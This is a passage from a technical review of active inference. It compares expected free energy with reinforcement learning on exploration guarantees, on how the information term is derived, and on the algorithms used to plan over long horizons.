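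Two nats is a lot of information to gain at every step, since an uncertainty that large requires at least eight equally likely possibilities. The T-maze has only 0.693 nats altogether. Wei says the condition is there partly for numerical reasons, because the proof replaces √(2I) with I, which is valid only when I is at least 2. Wei also notes that in many practical problems the uncertainty disappears within a few steps and the three agents behave almost identically.

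The condition also makes the bounds very loose. With I = 2 and the numbers above, they come to at least 360 and 320, but no agent can lose more than 20 when each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. Both are also upper bounds, so the agent with the smaller bound may still lose more. In the maze with a loss worth 0 and c = 0.5, the naive agent goes straight to an arm and earns 0.5, which is optimal, while the standard active inference agent goes to the cue and earns 0.45. The maze doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so this isn't a counterexample, but it shows that an information term can make an open-loop planner perform worse.

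A tighter limit holds for closed-loop active inference when the hidden state is fixed, the agent plans to the end, and its beliefs are exact. The total information it gains can't exceed the entropy H of its starting belief. Its plan maximises the sum of reward and information, so it gives up reward only when it gains at least as much information, and it loses at most H nats of log-preference compared with the reward-optimal agent. In the maze, that limit is 0.693 nats, and the actual loss never exceeds 0.179. If log-preference is β times reward, the agent loses at most H/β in reward. The limit no longer holds if the hidden state keeps changing, because there is always something new to learn.

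### Regret when the agent has to learn

Wei's agents know their model. For agents that have to learn it, researchers measure regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps T, the average loss per step stays constant. If it grows like √T, the average loss shrinks towards zero.

A planner that solves the Bayes-adaptive problem exactly has the lowest possible regret, averaged over its prior. Regret is the gap between what an agent that already knew the environment would earn and what the planner earns. The first amount doesn't depend on the planner, and the second is, on average, as high as it can be for an agent without that knowledge. Adding an information term therefore can't lower the average regret, but it could still help agents that can't do the exact calculation. Two results from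 2026 concern when it does.

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses a single point at which to test an unknown smooth function, with no planning over several steps. It maximises

weight × information gain − expected penalty

The regret bound holds if the weight on information gain is at least the lowest ratio of expected penalty to information gain among the options. The bound includes a term proportional to the largest weight the agent uses, so a very high weight weakens the guarantee. In a one-dimensional test with the penalty estimated correctly, the smallest of four weights (0.3) gave the lowest regret, and the largest (6) led the agent to over-explore. Information gain shrinks as the agent learns, so a weight large enough at first may later be too small. The guarantee applies to an agent whose designer sets the weight to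 suit the task, not to expected free energy with a weight of 1.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) analyses agents that plan over several steps. The agents act in repeated episodes of fixed length and count the transitions they have seen. The paper compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, an optimistic RL algorithm that scores each action by a high quantile of its belief about the value that follows. An active inference agent that samples its actions by softmax, at a fixed precision, has regret proportional to T. This is because it keeps taking every action with at least some fixed probability, not because of the information term.

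Always taking the best-scoring action doesn't solve the problem. The novelty of an action falls as 1/n after n tries, while the error in its estimated value falls only as 1/√n. For a machine that pays half the time, novelty is about 0.005 nats after 100 tries and the typical error is 0.05, ten times the novelty. After 10,000 tries the error is a hundred times the novelty. If an unlucky run leaves the estimate for the best action too low, novelty soon becomes too small to make the agent try it again. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem with four states and two actions in which this happens with probability at least 1/24, and the agent then never plays the best action again. For any fixed weight on novelty, there is a problem on which regret grows in proportion to T.

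They also show that the lasting preference for unpredictable outcomes in fully observed problems makes regret proportional to T, even if the agent knows the true transitions and rewards.

Their corrected version drops the term for states and replaces novelty with its square root, multiplied by the range of possible future values and a slowly growing factor. The square root falls as 1/√n, at the same rate as the error. This version has regret of order √T, but its bound is larger than the one for Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of states an action can lead to. So when the reward function stays the same, the information term has no advantage in these guarantees over an ordinary confidence bonus.

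Information gain does better when an adversary looks at the agent's data before each episode and picks a new reward function. Bayes-UCBVI's margin for error is large enough for any one reward function fixed in advance, but the adversary can find one for which it is too small. Regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes K, at a rate of at least K/ln K. Novelty doesn't depend on the reward, so the repaired active inference agent, starting from a uniform prior, allows enough margin for every reward function at once, and its regret grows at a rate near √K. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that older RL methods whose confidence sets cover the whole transition distribution have the same protection. They suggest that this protection matters for agents that set their own goals from what they have learned.

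## Is exploration derived from first principles or built into the objective?

Researchers introduce the information term in expected free energy through the formula they choose for the free energy of the future or through the prior beliefs they give the agent. The term doesn't follow from minimising free energy alone, and the preference scale sets its weight. This matters because proponents cite the derivation as a reason to prefer expected free energy to an RL bonus that rewards the same information.

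### The argument from consistency

Active inference rests on the free energy principle, Friston's theory that any system that persists behaves as if it were minimising its variational free energy. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, by Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, sets out the usual argument from this principle to expected free energy:

1. An agent has prior beliefs about which action sequences it will follow, and these beliefs help to determine what it does.
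2. By the principle, everything about the agent that can change, including those beliefs, changes so as to minimise free energy.
3. An agent that expected to follow sequences with high future free energy would follow them, and so would not be minimising free energy.
4. The only consistent prior belief is therefore that it will follow sequences with low future free energy. It doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to average over possible observations.

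*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) adds an informal argument that such an agent would explore because finding informative states now leaves its model less uncertain later.

The argument implies that the agent should minimise the free energy of the future, but it doesn't specify which formula measures that quantity. Much of the literature assumes the formula is expected free energy. Van Oostrum and colleagues, for instance, leave its derivation and motivation out of the scope of their mathematical description.

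### Two ways to carry free energy forward

Both candidate formulas use a biased model P̃(o, s), a joint distribution over future observations and states that favours the outcomes the agent prefers. The free energy of the future (FEF) keeps the form of variational free energy and averages it over the observations the agent expects. Next to expected free energy (EFE), it reads:

FEF = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

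EFE = E[ln Q(s) − ln P̃(o, s)]

FEF contains the belief the agent will hold after the observation, as variational free energy does. EFE contains the belief it holds before. The average of ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s) is the information gain, so

EFE = FEF − information gain

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* argues that FEF is the more natural extension because it keeps two properties of variational free energy. It is a divergence between the agent's belief and a model, and it is never less than the expected surprise, measured here against the agent's preferences. If the agent's inference is exact, EFE is below the expected surprise, and the gap is larger for more informative plans. In the maze, going to the cue first and going to an arm first have the same expected surprise, but EFE underestimates it more for the cue, so the rat goes there.

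The paper then splits each formula into a preference term and an information term:

FEF = −E[ln P̃(o | s)] + information gain

EFE = −E[ln Pref(o)] − information gain

The information gain has opposite signs, so an agent that minimises FEF in this form pursues its preferred outcomes while learning as little as it can.

Ordinary perception includes the same term. When the doctor's test comes back positive and she moves from 50/50 to 80/20, her free energy of 0.693 is the sum of the divergence of her new belief from her old one, 0.193, and a measure of how poorly the new belief predicts the result, 0.500. Including the divergence stops her from changing her mind more than the evidence warrants. At that point she already has the result. When she is still deciding whether to order the test, though, she can avoid changing her mind by not ordering it, so the same term counts against the test.

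The two split formulas seem to differ by twice the information gain, although the identity above says they differ by it once. The reason is that the paper divides the biased model differently in each. Schneider (2021), in *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, reads FEF as having no information term at all. Both readings are possible, depending on where the designer puts the preferences:

| Biased model | EFE | FEF |
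|---|---|---|
| Pref(o) × the agent's belief about s after seeing o | expected surprise − information gain | expected surprise |
| Pref(o) × the agent's belief about s before seeing o | expected surprise | expected surprise + information gain |

EFE is lower than FEF by one information-gain term in both rows. But an agent that "minimises its free energy in the future" may seek information, ignore it or avoid it, depending on two choices that the argument from consistency does not determine.

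An agent can still explore when this score gives no weight to information. With the biased model in the top row, minimising FEF is the same as maximising expected log-preference, and a closed-loop planner with that objective goes to the cue. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* ends with a similar conjecture, that deriving the best possible exploration will require a model that links time steps and includes learning. Bayes-adaptive planning already uses such a model and derives exploration from expected reward alone.

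### An approximation inside the information term

EFE contains an information gain only if the agent's belief after an observation, Q(s | o), can stand in for the biased model's belief, P̃(s | o). Schneider objects that these are different things even when the agent's inference is perfect. Q(s | o) depends on the plan the agent is considering, whereas P̃(s | o) describes the states the agent would be in if its preferences came true. If the biased model rules out no states, the two agree only for a plan that already leads to the preferred states. In general,

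exact EFE = usual EFE + average of D[Q(s | o) ‖ P̃(s | o)]

The extra term can be large for a plan that leads somewhere the agent doesn't want to be.

Schneider illustrates this with a mouse that can stay put or move to a place that has a 50% chance of containing a trap. A trap kills the mouse 20% of the time. Moving reveals whether there is a trap, but the mouse has only one move, so it can't use what it learns. The mouse moves 55% of the time under the usual formula and almost always stays under the exact one.

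The example is less damaging than it looks. To express that the mouse doesn't care whether it sees a trap, Schneider gives "trap" and "no trap" a preference of 0.5 each. The exact calculation then assigns preference only to hidden states that would produce those proportions. These are all at the starting place, where the mouse is equally likely to see either one. The other place gets zero preference even when it has no trap, because the mouse would reliably see "no trap" there. So the mouse using the exact calculation stays put largely because the equal preferences make it favor a 50/50 chance of seeing a trap, rather than making it indifferent.

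The algebra doesn't depend on the mouse example, however. Schneider shows that when preferences are attached to hidden states, as in Da Costa and colleagues' version, the exact score equals the divergence of predicted from preferred hidden states, plus ambiguity, and finds nothing in either term that promotes exploration. Suppose the rat can also stay at the centre of the maze, where it always sees the same thing, and that it likes the centre and the cue location equally. Its uncertainty about the prize side is 0.693 nats in both places, and neither place gives noisy observations, so the two score the same. The formula still contains the information gain from the cue, but the biased model assigns each of the two cue readings half the probability of the single view from the centre, which exactly cancels the gain.

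### A derivation from physics

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* mentions another derivation of EFE, from work by Friston, Da Costa and Thomas Parr in 2019 and 2020. The derivation starts from the steady state of a physical system, the distribution of states that the system settles into over the long run. This steady state is the same for every plan and serves as the preferences, while the predicted states depend on the plan. EFE then follows as a special case of a Gibbs free energy, a quantity borrowed from thermodynamics. The paper replies that one must then explain why an agent should minimise the Gibbs free energy. It also leaves open whether the continuous-time version of the theory, which it doesn't analyse, gives information-seeking a principled origin.

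### The free energy of the expected future

The same paper proposes a replacement with a simpler motivation: an agent should act so that what it predicts comes as close as possible to what it wants. The free energy of the expected future (FEEF) is the divergence between the two:

FEEF = D[Q(o, s) ‖ P̃(o, s)] = Σₛ Q(s) D[P(o | s) ‖ Pref(o)] − information gain

Unlike EFE, FEEF reduces to variational free energy once an observation is made, so one objective can cover both perception and planning. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) builds an RL algorithm on FEEF and shows that FEEF is an upper bound on a divergence that several existing RL methods try to minimise.

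The divergence inside the sum contains the negative entropy of the observations in each state, so FEEF equals EFE minus ambiguity. Since EFE is risk plus ambiguity, FEEF is the risk alone. Schneider derives the same result and suspects that FEEF agents may not seek information at all. In the maze, the cue and the arms have the same risk, so an agent that minimises FEEF has no reason to choose the cue. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* predicts that FEEF and EFE agents will explore identically because their information terms are identical. It also counts FEEF's attraction to unpredictable observations as exploratory, but in the maze this attraction cancels the information term, because the arms' extra noise equals the cue's extra information.

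The algorithm that Tschantz and colleagues built avoids the problem because its preferences cover only the reward, while its information gain is about how one state leads to the next. Noise in the reward therefore doesn't offset the information gained about those transitions.

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, sorts objectives like these into "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. Suppose an agent gives tea a preference of 0.7 and coffee 0.3. An agent that maximises expected log-preference, an evidence objective, always drinks tea. One that minimises the divergence from its preferences drinks tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%. The divergence objective rewards varied observations, and their variety is the sum of the information they carry and their noise. Information-seeking can therefore follow from a simple principle,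 that an agent should match a distribution rather than do as well as it can. But that principle is itself a choice, and it rewards noise as much as information.

### Epistemic priors

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* takes a different approach. It leaves variational free energy as it is and changes the agent's model, multiplying in the preference prior and three "epistemic priors":

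- a prior on action sequences, proportional to exp(entropy of the states the sequence is predicted to lead to)
- a prior on states, proportional to exp(−entropy of the observation in that state)
- a prior on pairs of observations and states, proportional to exp(information the pair gives about the model's parameters)

The paper proves that the variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average EFE of the agent's plans, plus a complexity term and a constant. The complexity term measures how far the agent's beliefs about the future depart from its own model. This result is stronger than the argument from consistency because the paper defines the functional completely and then derives EFE from it.

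However, the information-seeking is built into the priors. In the paper's T-maze, the prize side is a parameter that the cue reveals, and the agent's observations anywhere else are random, with two equally likely outcomes. The prior on states therefore gives the cue location twice the weight of any other. The prior on pairs doubles that weight again because the cue reveals the prize side. Before any planning, a route with one visit to the cue is four times as probable under the model as an otherwise equal route without one.

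The paper explains that it constructed the priors to produce EFE. The same proof would work for other scores. For example, if the sign in the exponent of the third prior were reversed, ordinary variational inference would produce an agent that avoids learning about its parameters. The construction therefore shows that EFE planning can be written as inference, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have these priors.

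These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference produces, whereas a prior normally states what the agent believes before inference. The agent has to find beliefs that are optimal under priors that those same beliefs determine. In the paper's tests, gradient descent reliably found such beliefs.

The construction's advantage is practical. Researchers can minimise the functional with standard tools, and the solution includes an action for each state, which let it outperform sequence scoring in the Reactivity Maze. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* presents a later version that makes the structure clearer by adding two corrections to the variational free energy, one for the entropy of the agent's actions and one that supplies the information terms. Without the second correction, the agent maximises expected return.

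### Control as inference

RL has its own way of turning planning into inference, called control as inference. Millidge and colleagues compare it with active inference. The method adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to the model for each time step, which means "this step was optimal" and has probability proportional to exp(reward). The agent assumes that the answer is yes and infers which actions would explain it. Minimising the variational free energy of this model gives a score with four terms:

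- the expected reward, with its sign reversed
- the divergence of the agent's beliefs about states from what its model of the dynamics predicts
- the divergence of its actions from a prior over actions
- the ambiguity of its observations

The state divergence is zero if the agent assumes it can influence the world only through its actions. Without that restriction, it plans too optimistically, as if random events will turn out in its favour. With a uniform prior over actions, the action divergence becomes a reward for random behaviour, as in soft actor-critic. The ambiguity term appears only when the state is hidden.

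The important difference between active inference and control as inference is that only active inference has an information gain term. Millidge and colleagues describe ambiguity as a term that control as inference has and active inference lacks, but this is true only when expected free energy (EFE) is written as pragmatic plus epistemic value. EFE can also be written as risk plus ambiguity.

They trace this to where each framework puts the preferences. Active inference puts them in the prior over observations, while control as inference puts them in a likelihood, the probability of "optimal" given the state and action. When they rewrite active inference with its preferences in the likelihood, the information gain disappears and the objective becomes that of control as inference for fully observed problems. This objective is the EFE entry in the lower row of the earlier table. They also formulate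 control as inference with fixed action sequences and active inference with state-action policies, so the form of the plan doesn't explain the difference.

The table below scores a single move in the maze under each objective, before the rat knows which side the prize is on. All three options have an average log-preference of 0. Lower scores are better, and the scores leave out constants.

| Objective | Cue | Either arm | Staying at the centre | The rat's choice |
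|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEF, preferences over observations | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| FEF, preferences in the likelihood | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 | centre |
| EFE, preferences over observations | −0.693 | −0.368 | 0 | cue |
| EFE, preferences over hidden states | −0.693 | −0.368 | −0.693 | cue or centre |
| FEEF | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | cue or an arm |
| Control as inference | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | cue or centre |

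All six are free energies of some kind, and only one of them reliably sends the rat to the cue.

### Where the exploration weight went

Tschantz and colleagues also see an advantage in not having to add exploration terms to the objective in active inference. The EFE formula has no explicit weight on an exploration bonus, but *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* shows that the preference prior sets that weight implicitly.

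Let r(o) be the reward for an observation, and let the designer turn it into preferences with a temperature τ:

Pref(o) ∝ exp(r(o) / τ)

A high temperature makes the preferences weak. The EFE of a plan is then

G = −(expected reward) / τ − information gain + constant

Multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number doesn't change which plan has the lowest score, so the agent can equally well minimise

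τ × G = −(expected reward) − τ × information gain + constant

This is the objective of an RL agent with an information bonus of weight τ. If the reward for a win is 1, the preference scale c is 1/τ. For example, in the two-move maze where a loss is worth 0, the rat that scores fixed sequences goes to the cue when c is below 0.65, or equivalently when τ is above about 1.54.

The two are equivalent for an agent that always takes the best-scoring plan. But an agent that samples its plan with a softmax also behaves more randomly when its preferences are weaker, as the rat did when it chose an arm after seeing the cue. So its preference scale sets both the weight of the bonus and the amount of random exploration, unless the designer adjusts the precision to compensate.

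Schneider makes a similar point about continuous observations. Designers often choose a Gaussian preference centred on a target, with a width σ. The penalty for missing the target by a distance d is then d²/(2σ²) nats, so the penalty for an error of 1 is 0.5 nats when σ = 1 and 2 nats when σ = 0.5. If σ is too small, the agent ignores information and may never find a good solution. If σ is too large, the agent may keep exploring after it can do the task. In theory this exploration stops when the information gain falls to zero, but in practice approximation errors can keep the gain above zero.

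Moving the weight into the preferences makes it easier to interpret than a bare multiplier, because the designer can ask how much more often the agent should expect a good outcome than a neutral one. Tschantz and colleagues also point out that an agent can learn a preference prior by Bayesian inference, and a learned prior would set the scale. One scale may also work across tasks. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* used a single scale for four control problems, with the goal about 7 nats above everything else, and found that a tenfold range of scales worked on the three problems where it varied the scale.

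But the theory doesn't determine the scale when a task comes with rewards instead of probabilities. As in Tiger, rescaling the rewards leaves the task unchanged but alters how much an active inference agent cares about information. Taken literally, a gap of 7 nats means that the agent expects to see the goal about 1,000 times as often as any other observation. A designer who picks that number because the agent then explores well is tuning how heavily the agent weighs reward against information.

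The information gain also has its own scale. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, this scale depends on the initial uncertainty of the agent's model and on the size of the features its neural networks compute. It grows with the number of state and observation dimensions, while the preferences do not. According to the paper, larger problems will therefore probably need a different scale.

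## How are plans found when there are too many sequences to score?

In the maze with the cue, the rat has nine sequences to compare. An agent with four actions that plans ten steps ahead has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences. A planner that also works out its response to each observation has to search a tree that splits at every action and every observation, so the number of branches is (actions × observations) to the power of the number of steps.

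| Steps ahead | Sequences, 4 actions | Branches, 4 actions and 5 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 400 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,200,000 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 10 trillion |

At a million scores per second, evaluating every ten-step sequence takes about one second, while searching the tree takes nearly four months. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On efficient computation in active inference*, give a larger example with 8 actions, 100 hidden states and 15 steps, which has 35 trillion sequences. They estimate that sophisticated inference would need about 3.5 × 10⁴³ calculations for this example. Closed-loop search, which lets an agent use what it learns, therefore takes more computation than scoring sequences, and an agent that replans has to repeat the search before every move.

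### Why one score per state isn't enough

Backward induction avoids this growth in ordinary MDPs. If two routes reach the same state with the same number of steps left, the best continuation is the same for both, so the agent works it out once and stores it. With 4 actions, 5 states and 10 steps, that takes 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 evaluations.

Expected free energy depends on what the agent believes, and two routes to the same place can leave it with different beliefs. Suppose the rat has to return to the centre after visiting the cue, and is now at the centre with one move left. If it has seen the cue, the correct arm is worth 0.8c in expected log-preference, and the rat has nothing more to learn. If it has waited at the centre instead, either arm is worth 0 in expected log-preference and 0.368 nats in information. A table with a single entry for "centre, one move left" can't hold both scores.

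The agent could store one entry per belief instead, but the number of beliefs it might reach can grow as fast as the tree. Sometimes several histories lead to the same belief. Ten of the doctor's tests can produce 1,024 sequences of results but only 11 beliefs, because only the number of positive results matters. A reward maximiser that can't see the state has the same difficulty. If the agent sees the state and knows the model, backward induction still works for the recursive form of expected free energy.

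### Searching fewer futures

Da Costa and colleagues suggest scoring sequences step by step and abandoning the poor ones. The agent first replaces its joint prediction of all future states with a separate prediction for each step. With 5 states and 10 steps, this cuts the number of probabilities needed for each sequence from 9,765,625 to 50. The agent then adds up the expected free energy one step at a time. If the running total rises well above the lowest complete total found so far, the agent stops scoring that sequence and gives it a very high score.

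In a fully observed problem, the agent can drop an opening once its running total is higher than the best complete sequence's score, without risk of discarding the best sequence. Each step adds a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total can't fall. The same is true of risk plus ambiguity, but not once the score subtracts novelty, because a sequence with a poor start could make up for it later by teaching the agent a lot. With four actions, dropping a two-step opening removes 65,536 of the ten-step sequences, but if all sequences score about the same, the agent still has to go through them all.

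Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs also use, samples the tree instead of covering it. Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, applied it to expected free energy in an agent that sees images. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) describes this agent as the most ambitious and complete of its kind. It has four neural networks: one turns an image into a belief about a compact hidden state, one predicts the image from a state, one predicts the next state after an action, and a "habitual" network guesses which action the planner would choose. The planner repeats a loop:

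1. Start at the present state and simulate a route forwards. In states already in the tree, pick actions at random, favouring those with a high value of U.
2. On reaching a new state, let the habitual network pick the action and the transition network predict what follows.
3. Calculate the expected free energy of the new part of the route and use it to update the estimates for every state along the way.

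The quantity U for taking action a in state s is

U(s, a) = estimated score + k × habit(a | s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N counts how often the planner has tried the action there and k is a weight. The second term resembles the confidence bounds of RL, but it makes the planner explore its own tree and not the world. (As printed, the formula uses expected free energy itself as the estimated score. Its sign has to be reversed, because lower is better.)

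When the search ends, each action's probability is its share of the visits. The search stops early if the leading action's share exceeds an even split by a set margin. In a task with four actions, the agent did best with a margin of about 0.8. With four actions, a share can exceed an even split by at most 0.75, so the agent apparently did best when the search never stopped early.

The amount of computation scales with the number of loops times the length of the simulated routes, which the designer can choose. However, the planner may never sample a good branch. Tree search is still slow. Fountas and colleagues needed about 4 days per agent to produce learning curves with the full planner, compared with 10 hours for agents that looked one step ahead or relied on the habitual network.

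*Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and Grześ, 2021) treats planning as learning the structure of a model. The agent adds possible futures to its model as it searches, rather than starting with all of them. The paper gives two ways to pass scores through the resulting tree. Passing them forwards, towards the leaves, gives each leaf the total for the route to it, which corresponds to standard active inference. Passing them backwards, towards the root, gives each action a score that reflects what the agent would do next, which corresponds to sophisticated inference. The tree can be the same in both cases, so whether the plan is open-loop or closed-loop depends on the direction in which the scores are passed.

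### Working backwards from the goal

Paul and colleagues apply backward induction to expected free energy directly. The agent begins at the last decision and scores every action in every situation by how far the predicted observation lies from its preferences. A softmax turns these scores into action probabilities. One step earlier, the score of an action is

immediate risk + average of the stored scores for the next step

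where the average runs over the next observations and over the agent's own next actions. The problem with 100 states, 8 actions and 15 steps needs a table of about 12,000 entries in place of 10⁴³ calculations. The paper describes the cost as linear in the number of time steps, states and actions. That describes the size of the table. Each entry also averages over possible next states, so the arithmetic can grow with the square of their number.

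The recursion works because the agent indexes its scores by the current state or the latest observation, not by its belief. In a fully observed grid, this loses no information. In the maze, however, a table indexed by the hidden state has separate entries for "prize on the left" and "prize on the right", so the agent plans as if it knew the side, and the cue has no value. If the rat has to return through the centre, a table indexed by the latest observation gives it the same scores there whether or not it has been to the cue, because it sees the same thing. The derivation also leaves out ambiguity for simplicity. According to the paper, ambiguity can be added back, but the scores still wouldn't depend on the belief.

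The same paper offers another way to shorten the search, which is to change the preferences. In a grid where the goal is eight moves away and the agent prefers only the goal, sophisticated inference has to plan all eight moves. If the preferences rise gradually towards the goal, four moves are enough. With four possible moves, that means 256 sequences instead of 65,536. The agent can learn such preferences with a rule adapted from Todorov's work:

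c(o) ← (1 − η) × c(o) + η × exp(reward) × c(next o)

Here c(o) is the preference for an observation and η is the learning rate. Todorov's original rule learns the desirability of each state, so the agent's "preferences" now contain what is called a value function in RL. The agent therefore doesn't need to look as far ahead.

### Planning in larger units

RL researchers have another way to avoid search, the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. It is a matrix M whose entry M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects when it starts from s, with later visits counting for less. If T holds the transition probabilities under some way of behaving and γ is the discount factor, then

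M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Rangarajan and Rao follow earlier work by Millidge and Buckley in multiplying M by one-step expected free energies instead of rewards:

long-run score of s = Σ M(s, s′) × G(s′), summing over all s′

The agent then moves to the neighbouring state with the best long-run score. For a grid of 81 squares, M has 6,561 entries, and the agent doesn't need to compare any sequences. If the goal moves, only G changes, so the agent can replan without relearning the grid's layout.

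M depends on how the agent behaved while learning it. Rangarajan and Rao use random exploration, so the long-run score describes what would happen if the agent moved at random from s. Choosing the best-scoring neighbour improves on moving at random but may not give the best route. Because each state's score is fixed, it also can't reflect that a state has become less informative since the last visit. Rangarajan and Rao note that in fully observed tasks the information gain is zero and expected free energy reduces to reward.

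They also use M to build a hierarchy. A clustering algorithm groups states whose rows in M are similar, and in a building these groups tend to match the rooms. For each pair of neighbouring groups, the agent learns a "macro action" that takes it from anywhere in the first group to the entrance of the second. Each macro action is a state-action policy, in the RL sense, and closely resembles an option. In a winding 9 × 9 maze with four groups, the agent reached the goal's group with a plan of three macro actions. However, the best plan in macro actions may not be the best plan in single moves.

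### Planning as one optimisation

An agent can adjust a single probability distribution over its whole future to minimise the objective, instead of scoring plans one at a time. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* does this for the T-maze. Stored as a full table, the distribution needs 180,256 numbers for four steps and, by the same formula, would need about 10 trillion for ten. Optimisation replaces the search, but the size of the problem still grows rapidly with the number of steps.

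The agent avoids this growth by keeping only the probabilities that link neighbouring steps. These are the probability of an action given the previous state, of the next state given the previous state, the action and the context, and of an observation given the state and the context. For the same maze, that is 240 numbers per step, or about 2,400 for ten steps.

Message passing uses the same structure, with each step exchanging summaries only with its neighbours. Forward messages carry predictions about where the agent will be, and backward messages carry how good each state is given what comes later, much like a value function in RL. The computation for one sweep is proportional to the number of steps. One sweep may not be enough, though, because the information terms depend on the predictions that the sweep changes.

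*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* cites a message-passing algorithm of this kind by Nuijten, de Vries and colleagues, and describes the objective in this work as a tractable bound on expected free energy. It also notes that keeping only neighbouring links makes the agent count information separately at each step. A plan that stays in an unfamiliar region therefore gets credit for the same discovery at every step, like the rat that stays at the cue.

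That paper then does without both tables and messages. Its agent learns a neural model of its surroundings and improves its plan by gradient descent through the model. The plan gives each action a mean, a spread and a set of gains that adjust the action to the state the agent reaches. Before each move, the agent:

- starts from two plans, the previous one shifted by a step and a fresh one
- simulates 16 trajectories of 40 steps, each with one model drawn at random from its belief
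- calculates how the score would change with each number in the plan, and takes ten small steps in the direction that lowers it
- keeps the better plan, carries out its first action and starts again

Ten gradient steps, each through 16 trajectories of 40 steps, take 6,400 simulated transitions in total. The sequences can't all be listed, because the actions are continuous.

The information terms stay cheap because only the last layer of each network has uncertain weights. For a hidden state with d dimensions, the information about the transition weights is

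(d/2) × ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

where φ is the vector of features that the network computes for a state and action, and S is a matrix that shrinks as data accumulate. For the pendulum task, where d = 3, the gain is 1.04 nats when φᵀSφ is 1 and 0.03 nats when it is 0.02.

Gradient descent finds a good plan near its starting point, which may not be the best plan. The paper reports that after ten steps, the score could still have improved by 0.1 to 4.3 nats. That gap is smaller than the random variation in one estimate of the score, and the search for the next move continues from where the last one stopped. The planning horizon is a bigger limit. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, every simulated trajectory satisfies the preferences equally badly, so the agent has only the information terms to guide changes to its plan.

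### Training a network to plan

Amortisation moves most of the computation for planning into training. A neural network learns to predict the planner's output, so the agent can act after one pass through the network. For example, the habitual network of Fountas and colleagues learns to reproduce the action the planner took in each state, and can later guide the search or replace it.

Other agents never run a planner. One network outputs action probabilities and a second predicts expected free energy. The second learns from a target such as

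score of the next step + its own prediction for the state and action after that

The critic in an actor-critic RL algorithm learns the same way, but from reward instead of expected free energy. Millidge develops an agent of this kind and classes it as "model-free", the RL term for agents that don't plan with a model. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* lists other variants, including one that trains a policy network on the free energy of past observations and one that uses a goal image as its preference and has no information gain term.

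A network that maps a state to action probabilities is a state-action policy as Da Costa and colleagues define it. If its input is a belief, it is a policy on the belief MDP. Because the network outputs action probabilities instead of a sequence of actions, an amortised active inference agent has the same form of policy as an RL agent. The two can still differ in the objective used to train the network, but most of that difference disappears if the objective has no information gain, as in the goal-image agent.

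Active inference has no unique map from states to actions, as Rangarajan and Rao point out, because the agent's beliefs change as it infers and learns. A network can still approximate a map from beliefs to actions if its input summarises what the agent has seen.

Novelty shrinks as the agent's beliefs change with experience, so a network that learned its values early on will keep sending the agent back to a slot machine the agent already knows well, unless the network is retrained or receives the counts of past results as input. RL agents whose value networks include an exploration bonus have the same problem. A planner that recalculates novelty before each move avoids it.

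### Sequence planning in RL

Some RL agents plan with action sequences. PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns an ensemble of neural networks that predict what happens next. Before every move, it samples action sequences, scores them by predicted reward and takes the first action of the best one. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, plans in the same way using a compact model that it learns from images.

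Both search with the cross-entropy method. In the version of PETS that *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* used for comparison, the agent draws 400 sequences of 25 actions, keeps the best 40, and draws the next 400 from a distribution fitted to those. Over five rounds, it scores 2,000 sequences per move. It simulates 20 trajectories for each sequence, for a total of a million simulated transitions.

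The active inference agent of Tschantz and colleagues also uses the cross-entropy method with an ensemble, but it scores sequences by the free energy of the expected future. Most of the other planners have an RL counterpart as well:

| How the agent finds its action | Scored by reward | Scored by a free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Samples sequences, keeps the best, replans | PETS, PlaNet | Tschantz and colleagues |
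| Monte Carlo tree search | Go programs | Fountas and colleagues |
| Backward table over states | backward induction | Paul and colleagues |
| Successor matrix | Dayan's original version | Rangarajan and Rao |
| Trained policy and value networks | actor-critic methods | Millidge |

Where the networks in PETS make different predictions, the agent hasn't yet learned how the world behaves. PETS uses this uncertainty mainly to avoid relying on plans that exploit errors in its model. If the designer adds the disagreement to the score as a bonus, the same search over sequences starts to favour actions that the agent would learn from.

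## Which approach explores better in experiments?

When reward is sparse, agents that plan with an information term explore better than agents that use the same model and planner to pursue reward alone. The evidence that they explore better than strong RL agents is weaker, because most comparisons change the model or the planner along with the objective. An active inference agent can do better in such a comparison because of its model or planner rather than its information term.

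### Early tests

Sajid and colleagues compared the two frameworks on a 3 × 3 version of FrozenLake, a standard RL exercise. An agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a frisbee, which scores 100. The frisbee is on one of two squares and a hole is on the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or has made 15 moves. Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers averaged the scores over 200 runs. In one version the frisbee stayed in the same place, and in the other it swapped places with the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

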